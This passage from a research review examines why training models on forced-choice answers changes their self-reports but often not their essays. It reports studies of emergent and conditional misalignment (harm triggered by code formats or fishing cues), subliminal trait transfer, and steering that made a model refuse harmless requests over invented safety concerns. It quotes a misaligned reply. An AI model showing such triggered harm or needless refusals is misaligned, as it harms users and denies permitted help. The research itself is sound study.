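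Training on choices improved short answers in two of the three cases and made them much worse in the third, AlphaMed. AlphaMed's score rose from 9.5% to about 24% when the prompt told it to reason step by step, so it still had some knowledge that it hadn't been using. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that its longer training or different reward may explain the poor short answers, but varying these in their own models made little difference.

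Other low scores also reflect the form of the reply more than medical knowledge. The model trained on ranked lists kept writing lists whatever format the question required, so the scoring program couldn't find an answer. The model rewarded for short answers became worse at them because the reward required only that the correct answer appear somewhere in the reply. It learned to give several answers at once, which the judge marked down.

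The medical study and *Omni-Thinker* are imperfect guides to lottery training, where the target is only the answer letter. Their models produced reasoning before each answer, so training could change how they reason as well as which letter they pick.

### Bad behaviour that depends on the format

The closest evidence about dispositions comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on nothing but number sequences. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) says the sequences included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and the neo-Nazi code 1488. When asked how to make a quick buck, the model replied, "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate."

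The model misbehaved mainly when the question kept the format of the training data. Even the reply quoted in Quanta Magazine is a short comma-separated list, much like a number sequence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) count this as an early case of harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues from training.

To study the effect in more detail, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would wish for. In one condition, they also instructed the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The questions stayed the same, so the instruction changed little besides the format.

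| Model and share of insecure code | Harmful answers, ordinary format | Harmful answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

These models would seem almost harmless if tested only in ordinary conversation. When GPT-4o trains on insecure code alone, the behaviour depends less on format, though Dubiński and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembles a coding task. They suggest that training changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to a context, and that ordinary conversations mostly counteract the general change.

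The subject of a prompt can also cue a trained behaviour. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave harmful advice to 8.7% of users who said they were bored on a fishing trip and to none who said they were bored on a road trip. A test that changes both the subject and the format, as most tests of free text do, can't show which change kept a trained behaviour from appearing.

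Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of the training data instead. One of their datasets consists of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model originally stated this taste in conversation, but in the rewritten version it writes a function that returns the same sentence. They similarly rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice. On average, changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5%.

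The format also affected what changed inside the model. From each trained model's activations, the researchers extracted a direction that corresponded to misaligned answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions for medical advice and odd tastes had a cosine similarity of 0.80, although the subjects have little in common. The directions for medical advice and the same advice written as code had a similarity of only 0.46. Format mattered more than subject in this comparison, at least for the direction this method extracts.

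Li and colleagues also measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. That correlation is somewhat inflated because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may itself allow more harmful answers. In the fourth, insecure code, closer prompts still drew more harmful answers but did not tend to be more open-ended.

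Training a model on answers that contain only numbers can also change how it answers in words. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how a model trained on number sequences from another model with a certain trait often becomes more likely to show that trait, or a related one, when asked a plain question such as what its favourite colour is.

How well a trait transfers through training on number sequences depends on the model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested three open models and found the largest effect in Qwen and little or none in Ministral. The numbers contained almost no visible clue to the trait. A classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing sequences from a model that favoured pandas from those of a control model, where 0.50 is chance. After training on numbers from a model that favoured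 a particular politician, Qwen also became less reluctant to discuss politicians at all, so training on numbers can also change how readily a model gives opinions.

### Lottery training also uses letters

Training on single letters doesn't always produce a change limited to that format. The risky and safe lottery models describe themselves differently from the base model, and GPT-4o could even go from picking letters to rating attributes on a numerical scale. Training on letters therefore can't by itself explain why Jo found no visible change in prose. A richer format doesn't guarantee that training will carry over to other formats either. The medical model, for example, could only write lists.

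Format could still explain part of the difference, because a one-word self-report is much closer to a letter than an essay about healthcare is.

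## Why does some forced-choice training reach self-report while other training stays in its format?

No single explanation fits all the results. The most useful one is probably that every lottery item rewards the same trait, while survey items reward many opinions whose effects largely cancel. But models can report preferences that share no trait, and some training on a single trait doesn't change self-reports. The tests may also explain part of the difference, since researchers asked the lottery models for a word or a number and the survey model for paragraphs.

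### Training items that push the same way

Each training item changes the model's weights a little. In the risky lottery data, the target is always the risky option, so these changes have something in common. They also differ, because the items cover different topics, such as memes and galaxies. If the common part adds up while the differences partly cancel, the model ends up leaning towards risk in general.

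Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 288 items adds 0.2 along one direction in the model, plus random noise of size 1. In a single item, the noise is five times as large as the signal. Over all the items, the signal grows to 288 × 0.2 = 57.6, while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of items, to about 17.

If the items are instead opinion questions, and 55% push towards a liberal outlook while 45% push towards a conservative one, the net signal is 5.8, a tenth as large as before. That is too small to detect above the noise.

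| Training data (illustration) | Items | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, all risky | 288 | 57.6 | 17 |
| Opinions, split 55 to 45 | 288 | 5.8 | 17 |
| Opinions, about as many as Jo used | 1,054 | 21 | 32 |
| Opinions, a hundred times the lottery data | 28,800 | 576 | 170 |

The opinion data would need a hundred times as many items to give as clear a signal as the lotteries. This estimate simplifies real training, where the pushes shrink as the model learns, and where a model can learn separate things about guns and healthcare that a single sum leaves out.

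Experiments with other kinds of training fit the idea. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the constant shift in the activations weakened when the training examples did not all share one concept. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect advice, and how broadly it misbehaved afterwards depended on the share of incorrect advice. However, those training answers were whole replies rather than option letters.

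Jo's survey items also had something in common, since most of them trained the model to be less certain. Their targets were spreads of answers, and the base model was usually too sure of one letter. The change carried over to the general-knowledge questions Jo tried. The closest equivalent to a lottery self-report would be to ask the model how sure it is of its answers, which Jo didn't do.

The main evidence that self-report doesn't require a trait shared across all the examples comes from random attribute weights. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o on choices alone, using different weights for each of a hundred shoppers. The weights average out to roughly zero across the shoppers, so the examples don't push the model in a common direction. GPT-4o still reported the weights moderately well. Perhaps the examples only need to push in the same direction within a group that the model can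 recognise, such as the 50 choices made as Macbeth.

Even that kind of agreement isn't enough for accurate self-report. After training on about 320 consistent choices per character, Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen model chose well but described its preferences badly. Cocola's numerical lotteries rewarded one trait throughout, but the self-reports were still noisy. Agreement among the items seems to help a change spread, but something else must determine which outputs it reaches.

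A simple test would be to mix safe targets into the risky data. With the invented numbers, the signal falls to the level of the noise when about 65% of the targets are risky, so self-reports should fade well before the mixture is half safe. Training on one-sided political letters should also change a model's description of its politics about as easily as training on lotteries changes its description of its attitude to risk.

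### A concept the model already has a word for

A model can call itself "risk-seeking" in one word only if it has a word for the trait. If the base model already represents risk, as the shared-concept hypothesis holds, training only has to strengthen that representation, which is already linked to the word.

One piece of evidence is that the risk vectors that produced the best self-reports also tended to match a word most clearly. Wang, Engels and colleagues read the ten words closest to each vector at layers 20 to 29 of Gemma 3 12B and counted how many had to do with risk or safety. The share roughly followed the strength of the self-reports, falling at the layers where training changed them less.

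Experiments on harmful behaviour suggest that training needs little information to activate a concept the model already has. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for wrong answers in a narrow subject such as car maintenance. A reward is a single number, which, like the single letter of a forced-choice answer, carries far less information than a written example. The model still became misaligned on unrelated questions. The researchers suggest that this kind of misalignment is easy to specify because the model may already represent it.

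But "liberal" and "conservative" are about as familiar as "cautious" and "bold", so having a name can't explain the difference between training on lotteries and training on opinions in general. Even a model trained to match the whole population could say briefly that it answers like the American public.

No single word describes a set of random attribute weights, such as a preference for a dark condo with high ceilings on a noisy street. GPT-4o could still report such preferences when the prompt named each attribute. A model can therefore report a disposition that has no single name if the question names its parts.

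Training on a trait also won't necessarily spread just because the trait has a name. Nie and colleagues lowered ten values that all have ordinary names, but in Qwen3 8B the effect on verdicts about Reddit posts ranged from large for security to slightly reversed for conformity. This is only indirect evidence about self-report, because the study trained on self-reports and tested judgements.

What a value is called may matter less than how the model represents it in use. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the document that Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models. They trained four open models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how each training run changed behaviour on all 66. If a is how well the base model's actions fit a value and a′ is how well the trained model's actions fit it,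 the score for an improvement is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the remaining gap to 1, so G is 0.5. When behaviour gets worse, G is the change divided by a, so −1 means the model never acts on the value any more.

They then tried to predict these scores before training. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the two values predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45 for the best methods. Comparing examples of the behaviour, without looking inside the model, also predicted them better than comparing descriptions did.

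The correlation of 0.45 suggests that a trait's effects spread to whatever the model represents similarly, and that names are a poor guide to that similarity. For example, the model could represent political letters and political essays very differently even if they shared every keyword. However, the correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the training answers were full replies rather than forced choices.

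Researchers could test whether a name matters by training a model on a consistent preference that has no name, such as always choosing the option that is both heavier and further away. If self-report depends on a ready-made concept, the model should learn the choices but be unable to describe the rule.

### Do choices and prose use the same representations?

A change in choices can only carry over to prose if the two depend on some of the same representations. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a case where they do. They gave Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time and let it pick which one to do. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. From the picks they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more often the task wins. They then fitted a formula that estimates the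 utility from x, the model's activations after reading the task:

estimated utility = w · x + b

They call w the "preference vector". Its estimates correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of tasks left out of the fitting, and at 0.83 when they left out whole topics.

The vector could also control the model's choice. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations over one task's text and subtracted it from the activations over the other's. The model then picked the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it picked the same task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

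Although the vector w came only from choices between two tasks, it also changed what the model wrote. When the researchers added w during open-ended requests, such as "tell me about yourself", the model asserted preferences and turned down work as beneath it. When they subtracted w, the model refused harmless requests because of invented safety concerns. The model's rating of its own willingness, on a scale from 1 to 10, went from 0 to 12. These are individual examples, but they are consistent with a larger test on harmful requests, in which adding w raised the share the model carried out from 0% to 65%.

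This seems to conflict with the steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, in which vectors built from choices in a gambling game barely affected self-reports. But Gilg and colleagues used a larger model and tasks from 14 topics, and varied choices may pick out a more general direction than choices in a single game.

However, the preference vector measures something very broad, roughly how favourable a task is to the model, so it's not surprising that it affects both choices and stated willingness. A trained opinion on healthcare might not have that general effect. Also, steering adds the vector from outside, and a model that responds to it won't necessarily learn it from forced-choice examples.

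In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the fitted vector predicted choices even better than in Gemma, but adding it didn't control them in the same way. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model's different architecture may be responsible.

A model can adopt different characters, or personas. The vector fitted to Gemma's default assistant predicted some of the choices of an evil persona, with a correlation of 0.24, although the two personas' utilities had a correlation of −0.15. So the personas seem to share part of a representation while using it to favour different tasks. But almost nothing transferred in either direction between the default Qwen assistant and a copy fine-tuned to be a sadist.

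Some training may stay in its format because the model takes on different personas in different formats. A survey question may put the model in the role of a respondent, while a request for an essay puts it in the role of an assistant. If training changes only the respondent's preferences, the essays won't change. This is speculation, since Gilg and colleagues didn't study surveys, but it would be easy to test by asking the trained model to write its essay as the person who filled in the survey.

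### One right answer or a spread of answers

A lottery item has one correct letter, whereas each of Jo's questions had a target share for every letter. Take a question with two options, where p is the target share for the first option and q is the model's current probability for it. If z is the difference between the two letters' logits, the training loss changes with z at the rate

dL/dz = q − p

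Training therefore moves z in proportion to p − q. If the target p is 100% and the model's probability q starts at 50%, p − q starts at 0.5 and shrinks without ever reaching zero. If the target is 60%, p − q starts at 0.1 and reaches zero when the model reaches 60%. At that point z is only 0.4, compared with about 3.5 for a model that gives the first option a probability of 97%.

If the push in the earlier illustration were one fifth as strong, the 288 risky items would produce a signal of 11.5. This is below the noise of 17, even though every item favours risk.

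The formula also implies that an extreme target has little effect if the model is already close to it. Nie and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models to give a value the highest rating instead of the lowest. The table shows the average change in the Reddit verdicts on their measure, where a positive number means a change in the intended direction.

| Training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
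|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the value's ratings to 1 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 18.3 |
| Raise the value's ratings to 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Both targets are extremes, but the models already rated most values highly, so raising the ratings required much less change. The target's distance from the model's starting point seems to matter more than how extreme the target is. Likewise, rewarding a lottery model for choosing gambles might teach it little about itself if it already prefers them.

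Dhoot and colleagues found mostly flat self-reports, which also fits this explanation, because they trained for moderate risk aversion and the correct answer was sometimes the gamble. But their training differed from the lottery training in other ways that could explain the result equally well.

In practice, a spread of answers on each item is hard to separate from disagreement between items. Suppose the risky option is the target in a random 60% of lotteries. The model can't tell which ones, so the best it can do is assign the risky option a 60% probability every time, as if each item had a 60% target. With opinions, the two can be separated, because a model can learn that the target is liberal on healthcare and conservative on crime. Each item then has a definite answer letter, even though the items disagree overall.

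Training on the public's most popular answer to each question would therefore be a good test. The model's essays on healthcare and crime should change if definite targets are what matter, and stay much the same if the items have to agree with one another.

### Assistants that decline to have opinions

Developers train chat models to say that they have no personal opinions and to cover both sides of a controversial subject. Because of this training, a change that shows in a model's forced-choice answers might not show in its essays. The model might put more probability on the liberal answer and still open its essay with a disclaimer and a balanced list of arguments.

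When Terry asked the base model to explain its ratings, it typically began by saying that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions or feelings. The training data contained only definite answers to a question about taste, which may have weakened this habit.

Written answers may also vary less than choices do. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes an analysis of 156,000 responses to the Political Compass Test from six models. The written answers had more in common than the stances the models picked. Models that pick different stances can apparently still make many of the same arguments, so training that changes a model's choices might leave most of its arguments unchanged.

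A model's description of itself could be similarly fixed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and they point out that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Training on answer letters would then have to overcome a stock description learned from many examples.

But this explanation applies to risk too, because chat models also say they have no attitude to risk. That is why lottery researchers removed the chat formatting or required one-word answers. Disclaimers could explain the contrast only because those researchers suppressed them and Jo didn't.

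They also don't always prevent a change. Dierking and colleagues trained chat models on one-sided cultural choices, and the models then argued for the trained side in prose. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared the usual GPT-4o with a version that had no safety training, and examples of bad advice made the two about equally misaligned. With reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training changed more. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so these comparisons are only a rough guide to what happens with opinions.

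If disclaimers are hiding a real change, that change should appear both when researchers remove the chat formatting before asking for an essay and when they give the same survey training to a model that has only been pretrained.

### One word or an essay

A small internal shift can reverse a one-word answer. Suppose training moves the logit for "risk" from 0.5 below the logit for "safety" to 0.5 above it. The probability of "risk", compared with "safety" alone, rises only from 38% to 62%, but the model's most likely answer changes from "safety" to "risk". In an essay, grammar and subject matter determine most of the words, so the same shift might change only a few of them.

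Small shifts are also harder to detect in essays than in logits, which researchers can read directly, with no sampling error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of essays that take a given side, they would need about 300 essays from each model, and Jo had 100.

Bozoukov and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Their models did worst on the word game, where some questions asked for a dictionary definition, an everyday scenario or a film title containing the hidden word. The comparison is loose because those models learned a word rather than an attitude, and they learned it from conversations. Shenoy and colleagues also asked open questions, and their models mostly failed without extra help.

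A short self-report prompt may also produce activations more like those for the training items than an essay prompt does. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning. The more the activations for training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly training shifted them, at least at the last token of the prompt. At that token, the model is about to answer a lottery item with a letter or a self-report question with one word, whereas in an essay it is about to begin an argument. Nobody has measured the overlap for these prompts.

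Still, training on narrow feedback can change longer self-descriptions. After Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", though the researchers hadn't asked it to describe itself. But the reward depended on whole replies, so the training shaped much more than the letter chosen in a forced-choice answer.

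Two untried tests would show how much the form of the question matters. Researchers could ask a lottery model for a paragraph about its attitude to risk, and ask a survey-trained model to say in one word whether it is liberal or conservative. If short answers are just easier to change, the paragraph should barely change, while the one-word political answer should follow any overall leaning in the survey data.

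### Model size

Jo's model has about a billion weights, far fewer than any of the lottery models. A small model might learn which letters to pick without being able to describe the change. The best evidence is that only the largest of Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen models learned to report its random preferences well.

Other comparisons show little effect of size. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini reported their random weights almost equally well. Shenoy and colleagues found no trend with size, although their models did so poorly that a trend would have been hard to see. The three models that Nie and colleagues trained all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain why the average effect on Reddit verdicts was more than three times as large in Qwen as in Falcon.

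Small models acquire the constant push that seems to drive lottery self-reports. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In Gemma 3 1B, which is about as large as Jo's model, training on false facts about baking left a trace in the model's activations on unrelated text, and that trace corresponded to words such as "culinary". The training used whole documents on one subject, so the result doesn't show that training on survey letters would leave a similar trace.

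Model size also has little effect on how models relate values to each other. Liu and colleagues measured how similar 66 values were to one another in models with 7 to 32 billion weights. These patterns of similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.84 between models. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) reports that models of all sizes tended to generalise from shallow preferences instead of the deeper values behind them, and suggests that scale alone is unlikely to change this. Neither study tested self-description.

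Larger models might share less between contexts than smaller ones. Gilg and colleagues raise the possibility that a smaller model stores the preferences of several personas in one representation, while a larger model has room to keep them separate. If so, training a larger model on letter answers to survey questions could affect its essays even less.

Swapping the models would test this explanation. If it is right, Llama 3.2 1B should learn the lottery choices but not describe them, and a model with at least 12 billion weights should write different essays after Jo's survey training.

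### A direct comparison

The lottery experiments and Jo's survey experiment differ in several ways at once.

| | Lottery experiments | Jo's survey experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 9 billion weights or more | 1 billion |
| Target | One letter, always for the same trait | Shares of the public for each letter |
| What the test asks about | The model | Mostly other subjects |
| Form of the answer | One word or a number | Free text |
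| Scoring | Match with training, or difference in logits | Reading for general trends |

Any of these could be responsible, and no published study seems to have trained one model on both kinds of data and given it the same tests. The experiment by Dierking and colleagues comes closest, but they used sentences as targets and didn't ask the models to describe themselves.

A direct comparison could use Gemma 3 12B, which is known to report its attitude to risk after lottery training. Researchers would train four copies on single letters, with 288 two-option items each:

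- one copy always picks the risky option, and another always picks the safe one;
- one copy gives the liberal answer to 55% of political questions and the conservative answer to the rest, and another gives the opposite answer to every question.

The political answers should depend on the subject, for instance liberal on healthcare and conservative on crime. If they were random, the copies could only memorise them, and it would mean little if the copies failed to describe the training. Before testing anything else, the researchers should check that all four copies choose correctly on unseen items.

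Each copy would then take three tests. In the first, it would choose one word from each of two pairs, "risk or safety" and "liberal or conservative". In the second, it would write a paragraph describing its attitude to risk and its political outlook. In the third, it would write essays that don't mention the model, on questions such as whether a young couple should put their savings into shares or whether the government should provide healthcare for everyone. Each copy would give at least 300 replies to each prose question. Judges who don't know which copy wrote a reply would rate its position from 1 to 7, and the result would be the difference between the two opposite copies.

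All the explanations allow the lottery copies to differ in their one-word answers, since that result is already known. They disagree about the rest:

| Explanation | Lottery copies' prose | Mixed-opinion copies | Further run to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items must agree | May differ | No clear difference on any test | One-sided political letters change political self-reports |
| The trait needs a ready-made word | Self-descriptions differ | One-word answers and self-descriptions differ, since "liberal" is a familiar word | A consistent preference with no name changes choices only |
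| Targets must be definite | May differ | Essays on the trained subjects differ | The difference disappears when the targets are spreads of answers |
| Disclaimers hide the change | Little difference | One-word answers differ, prose doesn't | Prose differs once the chat formatting is gone |
| One word is an easier test | Little difference | One-word answers differ, prose doesn't | Prose still hardly differs without chat formatting |
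| Small models can't express it | Differs | All three tests show a difference | The differences disappear in a model with 1 billion weights |

The paragraph of self-description is the most informative test because its subject is the model itself, as in the lottery experiments, but its form is the one Jo used. If the risky copy writes that it enjoys taking chances and the safe copy writes that it prefers certainty, the one-word format can't be the reason lottery training appears to generalize further. If both write the same balanced paragraph, the lottery result may be as tied to its format as the survey result, though that format is slightly broader.

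Several explanations could be true together: disagreement between items might make the internal change small, and disclaimers might then hide the change that remains. A run with one-sided political letters would help separate these explanations, because it removes the disagreement but keeps the subject. If the copies trained this way describe their politics correctly in one word but still write balanced essays, disagreement between items can't explain why the essays don't change.
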